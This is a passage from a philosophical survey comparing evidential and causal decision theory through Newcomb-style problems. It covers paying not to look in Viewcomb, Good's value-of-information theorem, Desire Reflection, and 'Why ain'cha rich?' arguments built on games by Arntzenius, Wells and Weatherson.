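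The argument also requires the predictor to use a simulation so detailed that the agent might be the one simulated. If the predictor relies on her genes, or on watching many people like her, a causalist has no such reason to take one box. The argument doesn't help in the twin prisoner's dilemma between selfish players either, because neither can cause the other to cooperate, though each may be unsure which twin she is. Carlsmith regards that game as one of the strongest reasons to reject CDT, so he concludes that uncertainty about who one is cannot save the theory. He adds that thoughts about simulations are not what persuades him to take one box.

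The same reasoning gives defenders of taking Left another reply to Bomb. The predictor there did run a simulation. If the simulated agent read the same note, then an agent who would take Left reads it as a simulation every time the game is played, and as a real person only when the predictor has erred. She is therefore almost certainly a simulation, and taking Left would keep a bomb out of the real box. MacAskill's description rules this out, since the agent is supposed to be certain that taking Left will set off the bomb and kill her, and so certain that she is real. But a faithful simulation would be just as certain and would be wrong, so a defender of Left can question whether the agent is entitled to her certainty. If she is entitled to it, she can't appeal to uncertainty about whether she is real as a reason to take Left.

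## Paying not to look inside the box

An evidentialist takes only the opaque box if she cannot see into it and both boxes if she can, so whether she looks matters a great deal to her. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem, which he calls Viewcomb, where the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before deciding or pay a fee to decide without looking. The payoffs are as usual, and the predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or two.

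Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time and that the evidentialist is a sophisticated chooser. She starts with what she would do at the second stage. If she looks, she will take both boxes, whatever she sees. If she pays, she will know no more about the opaque box than she knows now, so she will take it alone. She then works out what each course would indicate about the prediction:

- Look, then take both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000
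- Pay, then take one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 − the fee = $900,000 − the fee

She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. If the predictor were right 99% of the time, she would pay up to $979,000. A causalist would pay up to the same amount to bind himself to one-boxing before the predictor examined him, but he would be paying to make the predictor fill the box. The evidentialist pays after the predictor has finished, so her payment has no effect on what is inside.

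A causalist in Viewcomb pays nothing. He will take both boxes whether he looks or not, so the fee would gain him nothing.

Paying does not leave the evidentialist poorer than the causalist. When the fee is small, evidentialists average nearly $900,000 and causalists $101,000, so Wells needs a different game to argue that EDT costs its followers money. The objection to her choice in Viewcomb is that she pays to stay ignorant. She is about to decide whether to take only a box that may hold a million dollars, and she gives up a large sum to avoid finding out what is in it.

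### Why free information usually helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that seems to show that no rational person would pay not to look. According to Good's theorem, making a free observation before choosing is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing straight away, and it is better if the observation might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points out two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

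The woman with the umbrella thinks rain is 40% likely, and the forecast is right four times in five. Suppose she loses 3 units of utility by carrying the umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. Without the forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4, so she carries it and loses 3. If she reads the forecast first, there is a 44% chance that it predicts rain, and she will then carry the umbrella. There is a 56% chance that it predicts dry weather, which lowers her probability of rain to about 14%. She will then leave the umbrella behind, at an expected loss of about 1.43. Her overall expected loss if she reads the forecast is 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 1.43, or about 2.12, which is 0.88 less than if she doesn't.

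The general proof compares two quantities:

Choosing now: max over A of Σ P(E) · [ Σ P(K | E) · u(A, K) ]

Looking first: Σ P(E) · max over A of [ Σ P(K | E) · u(A, K) ]

As before, E is a possible observation and K a causal situation. In the first line, the agent picks one act and keeps it whatever she observes. In the second, she picks the best act for each observation, so the total cannot be lower. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise national income. It does at least as well by choosing the best tax scheme for each state as by imposing one scheme on all of them.

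Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not interfere with the facts or the available acts, as it does in a film he recalls where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalise on what she sees and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Someone who expects the news to make him irrational, or who always picks the worst option, has good reason not to listen. Finally, the proof uses Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

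An evidentialist in Viewcomb meets the first two conditions, because looking does not affect the money and she is sure that she will conditionalise and follow EDT. She does not meet the last one, because her acts are evidence of what is in the box. Skyrms uses the offer of a free look inside the box to show that the theorem fails for EDT.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz works out what must be true for Good's proof to work for an evidentialist. The probability that she sees a given thing if she looks must equal the probability that it is there if she doesn't look, whichever act she then performs. In Viewcomb, the probability of a full box is 0.1 if she looks, since she will then take both boxes, and 0.9 if she takes one box without looking. If it were 0.9 in both cases, looking would be worth 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, which is $1,000 more than choosing without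 looking, and she would look. The proof fails for her because it uses the same P(E) whether or not she looks.

Causalists can use the same P(E) in both lines as long as looking has no effect on what there is to see. Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to CDT on two further conditions. The observation must not change how much the agent values any outcome, or the chance of an outcome given an act and a causal situation, so it can only inform him about which causal situation he is in. Skyrms thinks that anyone who applies CDT properly will meet the second condition, because he will describe causal situations in enough detail to fix those chances.

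Schwarz doubts that this is enough, and describes cases in which a causalist would also rather not look. In one, the agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A predictor has put $1 in the black box if it expected him to look, or $2 in the white box if it did not, and has left the other box empty. The agent thinks both predictions are equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which he now values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. If he looks, he will learn nothing useful from the weather, but he will become convinced that the predictor expected him to look. He will then take the black box, which by his present probabilities is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

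In that example, the causalist changes his mind because he has looked, not because of what he sees, so looking may not count as an observation of the kind Good had in mind. Schwarz's other example avoids this problem. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if he had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Somebody then hands the agent a note, and he is 90% sure that it correctly names the box with the dollar. He can expect $1 if he ignores the note, but only $0.90 if he reads it, because he will then follow it. If a causalist would leave this note unread, he can't object to the evidentialist merely for declining free information, and must instead find something wrong with her reason for declining it.

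### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius thinks the problem is the foreseeable change of mind. He starts from Bas van Fraassen's principle that a person's probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have for it later. The woman with the umbrella satisfies this principle. She has a 44% chance of becoming 73% confident of rain and a 56% chance of becoming 14% confident, which average to her initial 40%.

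Arntzenius proposes the same rule for desires and calls it Desire Reflection. How desirable a person finds something now should equal the expected value of how desirable she will find it later. Her tastes may still change, so she can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she may not prefer to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will prefer to receive an orange for that lunch. To argue against EDT, Arntzenius needs only the weaker rule that conditionalising on new evidence should never by itself produce a violation of Desire Reflection.

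He tests EDT on Mary's small Newcomb problem, in which the prize box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Mary types her choice into a computer and sees what the boxes contain before anyone carries out her instruction. By then she is no longer quite sure what she typed, so she can still ask which choice it would be better to have made. The table gives the values EDT assigns at each point, assuming she first thought she was equally likely to take one box or both, and so that the prize box was equally likely to be full or empty.

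| | Before looking | If the prize box is full | If it is empty | Expected later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize box only | $9 | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| Both boxes | $2 | $11 | $1 | $6 |

A different starting probability would change the figures in the last column, but taking both boxes would still come out $1 ahead there.

The cause of the reversal lies in the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. Before Mary looks, her probability that the prize box is full, given that she takes it alone, is 0.9. After she looks, this conditional probability will be 1 or 0, and she thinks these equally likely, so its expected value is 0.5. In general, for an outcome O and an act A, the two quantities are:

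Present conditional probability: Σ P(E | A) · P(O | A and E)

Expected later conditional probability: Σ P(E) · P(O | A and E)

The two are the same if A is no evidence about what she will observe. They can differ when a predictor has filled the boxes, because A is then strong evidence about what she will observe.

In the causalist's formula, the probabilities of the causal situations do not depend on the act. His expected later probability for each situation equals his present one, so the expected later value of each act equals its present value. Arntzenius shows that this equality holds whenever an act and a causal situation together determine the outcome. In a world that is partly a matter of chance, it still holds if the causal situations are specific enough to fix the chance of each outcome given each act, and the information concerns only the world before the act. A causalist who uses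 less specific causal situations can violate Desire Reflection, and Arntzenius takes this as a reason to make them specific.

The blog post *Desire Reflection*, which Schwarz wrote in response, gives a counterexample without a predictor. Mary can buy a $1 lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she does not buy one, an administrative error gives her a 0.01% chance of winning anyway. She sensibly buys the ticket. Later, having forgotten whether she bought it, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, it would be better news that she hadn't bought a ticket, because she would then have a dollar more. She could foresee all this when she bought the ticket, and it gave her no reason not to buy it. Schwarz concludes that a person can rationally do something even though she is certain that she will later hope she didn't.

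Another way of extending van Fraassen's idea to desires does not count against EDT. On the supposition that Mary will later value an act at a certain amount, she should value it at that amount now. Suppose she will later value not having bought a ticket at $1,000. Then she must have won, and winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her today. Schwarz shows that this version, unlike the averaging version, follows from van Fraassen's principle about belief.

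A causalist can accept the lottery example but interpret it differently. A winner who has forgotten whether she bought a ticket should conclude that she almost certainly did, and that without it she would almost certainly have lost. By the causalist's standard, she has nothing to regret. The example therefore shows that Desire Reflection is implausible if desirability means how good it would be to learn that one had performed the act, but not that an agent may let this measure guide her choices, as the evidentialist does. If a reliable oracle told Mary whether she would win before she decided about the ticket, EDT would recommend keeping her dollar in either case. Beforehand, she would value buying without consulting the oracle at $499 and consulting it at 10 cents, so she would pay up to $498.90 not to hear its prediction.

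### The better-informed friend

Arntzenius supports the weak form of Desire Reflection with an argument about advice. Suppose a friend started with the same beliefs as you and wants the same things. He has since learned something that he is not allowed to tell you, but he can advise you. Surely you should follow his advice. Your future self, after looking in the box, will be such a friend, and you already know that she would advise you to take both boxes.

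Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds the argument persuasive. He calls the principle behind it General Preference Reflection, which says that if you prefer A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. By "prefer" he means "regard as the better choice", so his lottery ticket example is no objection to the principle. He also connects the principle with dynamic consistency. Suppose you register a choice, then learn the answer, and can then change your choice for a small fee. If you violate the principle, the plan you like best is to choose B and stay with it, but you know that you will pay to switch to A.

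EDT violates the principle in Newcomb's problem, so evidentialists need a reason to reject the principle. Ahmed gives the case of a soldier who can spend his money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, which matters far more to him than drink, so he should buy it. But suppose a time-traveller first tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed argues that armour is a waste of money if he is going to die and unnecessary if he is going to survive. He would therefore choose drink whichever answer he heard, even though he should buy armour if he hasn't been told.

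Schwarz denies that the soldier should choose drink over armour whichever answer he hears. Suppose he learns that he will die and decides against the armour. He should then expect to die without it, quite probably in an attack it would have stopped, and that should make him doubt his decision. If he learns that he will survive, he may be content to go without armour if he does not mind being wounded. But if he expects to buy the armour, he should also think it may be what saves him, and be content to buy it. Schwarz suspects that people's reactions to the soldier will divide as they do over Newcomb's problem. If so, the example will convince only those who would take one box anyway.

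Much the same is true of the argument from the friend. Both sides would take a friend's advice about carrying an umbrella if he had seen tomorrow's weather, but they disagree about a friend who has seen something that their own choice is evidence of. A friend who has seen inside the box will say "take both" whether it is full or empty, so his advice doesn't change the evidentialist's probabilities, and she still takes one box. She would pay nothing to avoid hearing his advice, but she would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid hearing his reasons, because they would reveal what is in the box.

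A causalist will find this absurd, since the evidentialist already knows that she would accept the explanation. She can reply that his advice is right only for someone who has seen inside the box, because one-boxing is still a sign of the million for someone who has not. The reply is consistent, but it requires her to guard against her own later judgement, which she would make with more evidence and the same aims.

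### Making the act depend on the facts

Ahmed and Salow argue that turning down free information is sometimes sensible for reasons that have nothing to do with predictors. Their first example is a clock with a single hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. At a glance, you can tell the hand's position to within one on either side. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, you should decline both bets, because each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose you look when the hand is at 53. You can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand is, you will buy the losing bet if you look, so you do better not to look.

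Good's proof assumes that the possible observations exclude one another, so it does not cover the clock, where they overlap. When the hand is at 52, what you learn is compatible with its being at 53, where you would have learned something slightly different. Ahmed and Salow's other example involves people who care about certainty in a way that expected utility theory forbids. Many people would rather have $1 million for sure than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, but would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. A partial report of the lottery draw can make the two decisions look alike, and so lead such a person to choose an option that she now rejects.

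In place of Good's theorem, Ahmed and Salow defend a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She can do this without learning the answer herself, for example by programming a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another. By her own judgment, this cannot leave her worse off, because she could program the same act for every answer. They hold that looking before choosing is rational if and only if it makes her act depend on the answer in the way she would now want.

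Ahmed and Salow do not discuss Newcomb's problem, but Conditionality fits what the evidentialist does in Viewcomb. If she could program a machine to choose for her based on what the opaque box held, she could have it take only that box in either case. She values that option at $900,000, so she would gladly use the machine to bind herself. Looking gives her no such control, because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, which she now values at $101,000. She can therefore accept Conditionality and still pay not to look.

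This answers the charge that declining free information is irrational in itself, but it does not remove Arntzenius's worry. The person who glances at the clock learns something imprecise, and the person who values certainty breaks a rule of expected utility theory. By contrast, if the evidentialist in Viewcomb looked, she would see exactly what is in the box and calculate as her theory requires, yet she still expects that she would make what she now regards as the wrong choice.

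Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use a similar game with a $1 fee, and think that it does only limited damage to EDT. They want a clear case of what Lewis called managing the news, and in their view the payment is not one, because it prevents a later choice that the agent can already see is a mistake by her present standards. They prefer an example in which no later decision is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a lamp flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that the lamp flashes red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he will decide the same way whenever he sees red.

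If John would not pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he would pay, he may now be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself or at one that followed a green light he has forgotten. If he has forgotten a green light, the two lights cancel out as evidence and the chance of torture is only 50%. His overall probability of torture is somewhat lower if he pays, so under EDT he should pay, although the dollar does nothing to protect him. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed question about how to reason without knowing which round it is. On one view, John learns from seeing red only that the lamp flashes red at least once, and his probability of torture is then no lower if he pays.

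## Games in which evidential agents predictably end up poorer

Evidentialists who pay not to look inside the opaque box still end up richer than causalists who look for free. To turn "Why ain'cha rich?" against EDT, a critic therefore needs a different game, in which evidentialists can foresee that they will lose money and that causalists will not. Such a game would be awkward for evidentialists, because their main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer.

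### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius proposed a bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each one, Mary must place one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

If this is all she knows, EDT and CDT give each bet the same value. Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and betting on the Red Sox is worth 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. But just before she bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

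Suppose Mary is an evidentialist and hears that she will win her bet. She would then gain $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she would lose $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox, so she backs the Red Sox again. She therefore backs the Red Sox in every game. Because the Yankees win nine games in ten, she loses an average of $0.70 a game.

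A causalist cannot affect the games, so his causal situations are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win". Arntzenius assumes that the announcement alone gives the causalist no evidence about which team will win, so his probability for the Yankees stays at 0.9. He bets on them every time and gains an average of $0.70 a game.

The Red Sox bet is better after either announcement but much worse overall, because the two bets usually go with different announcements. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears "you will win" before nine games in ten, while someone who always backs the Red Sox hears it before one game in ten. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. One option does better within every subgroup but worse in the whole population, because the people who choose it are concentrated in the unfavourable subgroup.

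The causalist would make the same mistake if he took "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" as his causal situations, since the Red Sox bet pays $1 more in both. Arntzenius rejects this division because winning is correlated with the choice of bet. But he still thinks "full" and "empty" are the right causal situations in Newcomb's problem, even though a full prize box is correlated with one-boxing, so he asks causalists to avoid such correlations only in normal circumstances. A simpler reason for causalists to treat the two cases differently is that placing the other bet can change whether one wins, whereas taking the other box as well cannot change what is in the prize box.

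### Why the baseball argument fails

In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, Ahmed and Price (2012) object that the example is subtly incoherent, which undermines its force against EDT. Wells would like such an argument to succeed, but he agrees that this one is unsound. EDT recommends the Red Sox only once the bettor has heard the announcement, and by then that bet has the better expected return. Among bettors told they will win, Red Sox backers gain $2 and Yankees backers gain $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. The claim that EDT recommends a bet with an average loss of $0.70 combines the advice EDT gives after the announcement with the average the bettor expected before it.

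Ahmed gives a similar answer in his book, according to Schwarz. For Ahmed, an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who has just heard that she will win can foresee this, so the Red Sox bet is not foreseeably worse for her. Schwarz objects that judging a theory by the expected payoff of its advice at the time of choice, calculated with conditional probabilities, already applies EDT's standard.

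Wells considers an obvious repair to the example, in which Mary can pay a small fee before the series begins to silence the predictor for good. She can foresee at that point that the announcements will lead her to back the Red Sox. The evidentialist pays the fee, backs the Yankees in every game and gains $0.70 a game on average. If the causalist could skip the fee and still expect to back the Yankees every time, he would predictably end up richer than the evidentialist by the amount of the fee.

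But he cannot expect this if he knows that he follows CDT. Suppose he hears that he will lose. CDT then recommends the Yankees only if he thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to win. Since he is bound to lose, the Yankees will win exactly when he backs the Red Sox, so he must be more than two-thirds confident that he will back the Red Sox. He cannot be that confident if he also expects to follow CDT's advice and back the Yankees. The surer he becomes that he will bet on one team, the more CDT favours the other. Wells concludes that he too will pay to silence the predictor, which leaves him no richer than the evidentialist.

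Arntzenius avoided this difficulty by assuming, in a footnote, that the causalist does not know he is a causalist and has no probabilities about which bet he will place. The assumption is hard to accept in an argument about what agents can foresee. Someone who is certain that he will lose his bet and 90% confident that the Yankees will win is committed to being 90% confident that he will back the Red Sox, whether or not he has thought about it.

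### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own game doesn't have this problem, because the same option is best under CDT whatever the agent expects to do. The game starts from his earlier example, in which a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or needlessly pay $3,000 for it.

Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it. The predictor then sets the light as follows:

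| | It expects the player to buy | It expects the player to take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the cheque | A fair coin decides | On |
| The box contains the invoice | Off | A fair coin decides |

At the first stage, the player either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it. At the second stage, she either buys the box or takes it for free. The light only provides information, since neither the contents nor the price of the box depends on it.

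Before she sees the light, EDT and CDT both favour taking the box for free. The cheque is 50% likely regardless of what she does or what the predictor expected. Buying is therefore worth 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000.

Because of the light, her choice is evidence about what is in the box. Suppose the predictor expects 100 people to buy the box and another 100 to take it free. In each group, 50 boxes contain a cheque and 50 contain an invoice. Among the expected buyers, the light is on for about 25 of the people with cheques and for nobody with an invoice. Among those expected to take the box free, it is on for all 50 with cheques and about 25 of those with invoices.

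If the light is on, everyone the predictor expects to buy has a cheque, compared with two-thirds of those it expects to take the box free. If the light is off, a third of the expected buyers have a cheque, and none of the others do. In both cases, the expected buyers are more likely to have a cheque. Since the predictor is nearly always right, buying is evidence that the box contains a cheque.

At 99% reliability, the chance of a cheque when the light is on is about 99% if the player buys and 67% if she takes the box free. The evidentialist therefore values the two options at:

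- Buy: 0.99 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $7,000 = $2,900
- Take it free: 0.67 × $6,000 − 0.33 × $4,000 = $2,700

When the light is off, the chances are 33% and 1%, and the same calculation gives:

- Buy: 0.33 × $3,000 − 0.67 × $7,000 = −$3,700
- Take it free: 0.01 × $6,000 − 0.99 × $4,000 = −$3,900

The following table collects all of these values:

| | Before she sees the light | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
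| Buy the box | −$2,000 | $2,900 | −$3,700 |
| Take it free | $1,000 | $2,700 | −$3,900 |

Here again, an option that looks worse at the start looks better after either observation. Buyers do slightly better than people who take the box free, whether the light is on or off. But buyers see the light on only about a quarter of the time, compared with about three-quarters for people who take the box free, so buyers more often see it off, which goes with an invoice.

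The game requires a much more reliable predictor than Newcomb's problem does. A cheque is worth $10,000 more than an invoice and the box costs $3,000, so EDT recommends buying the box only if doing so raises the probability of a cheque by at least 30 percentage points. At 99% reliability, the increase is about 32 points. It falls to 30 when the predictor is right a little under 97% of the time. With a less reliable predictor, an evidentialist would look at the light and take the box for free.

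With the 99% predictor, a sophisticated evidentialist reasons backwards. If she looks at the light, she will buy the box whatever she sees, so looking is worth −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will learn nothing new and take the box for free, so paying is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee, and would have paid up to $3,000. She loses an average of $1,000 per game.

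A causalist who looks at the light calculates that, whatever the box contains, he keeps $3,000 more by taking it free than by buying it, however confident he is about which he will do. He looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells illustrates the averages by imagining that both players face the game once a month for many months, each time believing it is the only time and remembering no earlier rounds. The causalist's savings grow while the evidentialist's shrink. The evidentialist can foresee this and wish that she made decisions as he does.

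### Whether the players have the same opportunities

Wells thinks this comparison is fair, unlike the one in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives one-boxers a chance at the million and mostly denies it to two-boxers. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin fills the box before the predictor does anything, so evidentialists and causalists get cheques equally often. The difference in their wealth therefore comes from their choices. Wells gives causalists a taunt of their own to use against evidentialists ("when it's fair, why ya poor?"), and he argues that the best explanation of the difference is that CDT gives rational advice and EDT doesn't.

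His game does not contradict Lewis's standoff result, since the predictor does not pre-reward either choice. The evidentialist ends up poorer because she pays $2,000 to avoid a waste of $3,000.

She would not need to pay if she could bind herself for free to look at the light and then take the box without buying it. She would then gain $1,000 on average, as the causalist does. Wells replies that this would be a different game, and that the causalist does well in the original one without any such help.

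Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can yield four different decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all of them, although they typically have better opportunities for money. He also claims that causalists end up poorer than evidentialists in another case, despite having the same opportunities.

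Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's complaint by what the players believe at the first stage. The evidentialist knows that she will use EDT at the second stage, and the causalist knows that he will use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light, which is relevant to whether they should pay not to look. In Ahmed's view, comparing their winnings at the first stage is therefore unfair, because their situations differ in a relevant way.

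The game's payoffs partly support the complaint. Among players who have already seen that the light is on, those who buy average $2,900 and those who take the box free average $2,700, so the people who follow EDT are richer. They are also richer among players who have seen that the light is off. Before anyone has seen the light, a player who expects to buy if she looks does better to pay the fee, and EDT recommends paying it. A player who expects to take the box free does better to look, and EDT would recommend looking if he followed it. So EDT never recommends the option with the worse average at any single point of choice, as long as we compare only people with the same information and the same expectations about themselves.

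But the buyers who see the light on are richer because nearly all of their boxes contain cheques. Wells would say that they had better opportunities and wasted $3,000 each. At the first stage, the two players have different expectations only because they follow different theories, so the evidentialist's expectation that she would follow EDT is a strange excuse for her losses.

Weatherson gives another reason to doubt that Ahmed's complaint helps evidentialists. Players in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs. A causalist expects to take both boxes and so expects the opaque one to be empty, while an evidentialist expects to take one box and so expects it to be full. If this kind of difference makes it unfair to compare winnings, the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

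An evidentialist could reply that in Newcomb's problem her belief about the opaque box varies with the choice she is making now, whereas in Newcomb Coin Toss the relevant belief concerns a later choice that she cannot control at the first stage. This distinction is reasonable, but it requires her to treat her own future reasoning as an unfortunate circumstance, like a dishonest dealer. It also doesn't answer the complaint from Viewcomb, because in both games she pays to stop herself from doing what EDT will recommend once she has looked. In Newcomb Coin Toss, unlike in Viewcomb, she cannot reply that she still ends up richer than the people who looked.

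A game with no second stage would avoid the dispute about future choices, and Isaacs and Levinstein's example of the prisoner and the coloured lamp comes close. The prisoner, John, can pay $1 to rig any later light, but paying has no effect on the coin that decides whether he is tortured. Among many prisoners in his position, the captors would torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't, and the payers would be $1 poorer.

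An evidentialist will reply that these are the wrong groups to compare, since John already knows that the light is red. Of the occasions on which a payer sees red, about 87% are followed by torture, compared with 90% for non-payers. The figure is lower for payers only because they rig the lamp, which makes them see extra red lights when the coin has landed heads and they are safe. Paying the dollar therefore looks like good news if we count occasions of seeing red but a waste if we count prisoners, and the figures don't settle which count John should care about.

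### Coins and signals

Weatherson instead wants to show that evidentialists cannot consistently rely on "Why ain'cha rich?" at all. He uses a signalling game, in which a player's choice may reveal something that she knows and her opponent does not. Evidentialists end up much poorer in this game than the followers of one version of CDT.

A fair coin lands heads or tails, and the player sees the result but the predictor does not. The player then publicly chooses Up or Down. After hearing her choice, the predictor guesses how the coin landed, and it wants to guess correctly. The player receives the following payoffs, in units of utility:

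| Coin | Player's choice | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the coin lands, the predictor forecasts the player's whole policy, and it is almost always right. If it expects her to choose Up on heads and Down on tails, it can tell from her choice how the coin landed. If it expects the same choice either way, it can't infer the result from her choice, so it guesses by tossing a coin of its own. It does the same if she makes a choice it did not expect on either result.

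When the coin lands heads, any sensible theory recommends Up, which yields at least 40, while Down yields nothing. The predictor knows this. The theories disagree only about what to do on tails, where the player's expected payoffs are:

| | Predictor expects Up on tails | Predictor expects Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | 34 | 40 |
| Choose Down | 22 | 44 |

In the left column, the predictor tosses a coin whatever the player does, because Up gives it no information and Down surprises it. Choosing Up is then worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34, and choosing Down is worth (0 + 44) / 2 = 22. In the right column, the predictor takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Choosing Up is then worth 40, because the predictor guesses wrongly, and choosing Down is worth 44, because it guesses correctly.

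Since the predictor is almost always right, the evidentialist expects 34 if she chooses Up and 44 if she chooses Down, so she chooses Down. Over many rounds, she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42.

### What a causalist should do on tails

CDT's advice is less clear. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better whatever the predictor expected, so a causalist does not need to know how likely each prediction was. Here, the better option, Up or Down, is whichever one the predictor expected. To apply Lewis's formula, the causalist has to assign a probability to each prediction, but those probabilities depend on how likely he thinks he is to choose each option.

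Causalists have responded to this difficulty in several ways. Weatherson takes CDT to be a family of theories, which agree that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but disagree about cases like this one. He sorts nine recent proposals into four groups:

- Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson let the causalist follow EDT when neither option is better under both predictions. He compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down.
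- J. Dmitri Gallow, Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare how much each option gains when it is the better one. Up is better by 12 if the predictor expected Up, and Down is better by only 4 if it expected Down. The causalist therefore chooses Up.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco hold that either choice is rationally permissible.
- James Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to choose each option when he starts deliberating. With these payoffs, Up has the higher causal expected utility as long as the agent thinks it more than 25% likely that the predictor expected it.

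We therefore can't compare the winnings of causalists and evidentialists in this game without saying which causalists we mean. Those who agree with Arntzenius and Gustafsson about tails will average 42, as evidentialists do.

Weatherson compares EDT with Gallow's version of CDT. A follower of Gallow's theory chooses Up on both heads and tails, so the predictor learns nothing from the choice and always guesses by tossing a coin. The four possible payoffs are then equally likely and average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127, about three times what the evidentialist gets.

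All of his advantage comes from heads, where both players choose Up. On tails, the evidentialist chooses Down and gets 44 units, while Gallow's follower averages 34. But because she would choose Down on tails, the predictor can infer heads when she chooses Up. She gets 40 on heads, while Gallow's follower averages 220. If she chose a policy before the coin toss, she would therefore prefer to choose Up whatever the result. Once she has seen tails, nothing she does can affect what she would have won on heads, and under EDT she should take the 44.

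### The payoff that neither player considers

Gallow's follower chooses Up on tails because 12 is more than 4, not because of the 220 he can expect on heads. To show this, Weatherson replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable, x. As long as x is positive, both players still choose Up on heads, and x doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails. The evidentialist never receives x, because the predictor always knows when the coin has landed heads, so her average stays at 42. Gallow's follower averages (40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4, which is (108 + x) / 4.

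The two averages are equal when x is 60. If x is 400, Gallow's follower is far richer. If x is 40, he averages 37 and the evidentialist is richer. So which of them ends up with more depends on x, which neither player considers on tails, the only point where they disagree. It would be very strange if changing x could change which of them was choosing rationally on tails.

Weatherson traces this to a feature the two theories share. Both are consequentialist in Hammond's sense, meaning they evaluate a choice by what can still happen as a result of it or after it. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument instead depends on which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start, and so on payoffs in parts of the game the player can no longer reach. Weatherson concludes that a defender of EDT can't consistently use the argument. Ahmed and Price infer that one-boxing is rational from the fact that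 everyone can see that one-boxers do better on average. By the same inference, choosing Up on tails would be rational when x is 400, but EDT advises against it.

He does not think that the game refutes EDT, or that it supports Gallow's theory, whose followers do worse than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem. For almost any two theories, he says, someone can construct one game in which the first does better on average and another in which the second does. Winnings in one game would support a theory only if someone showed that no other game favours its rival. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly denies that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise to other problems.

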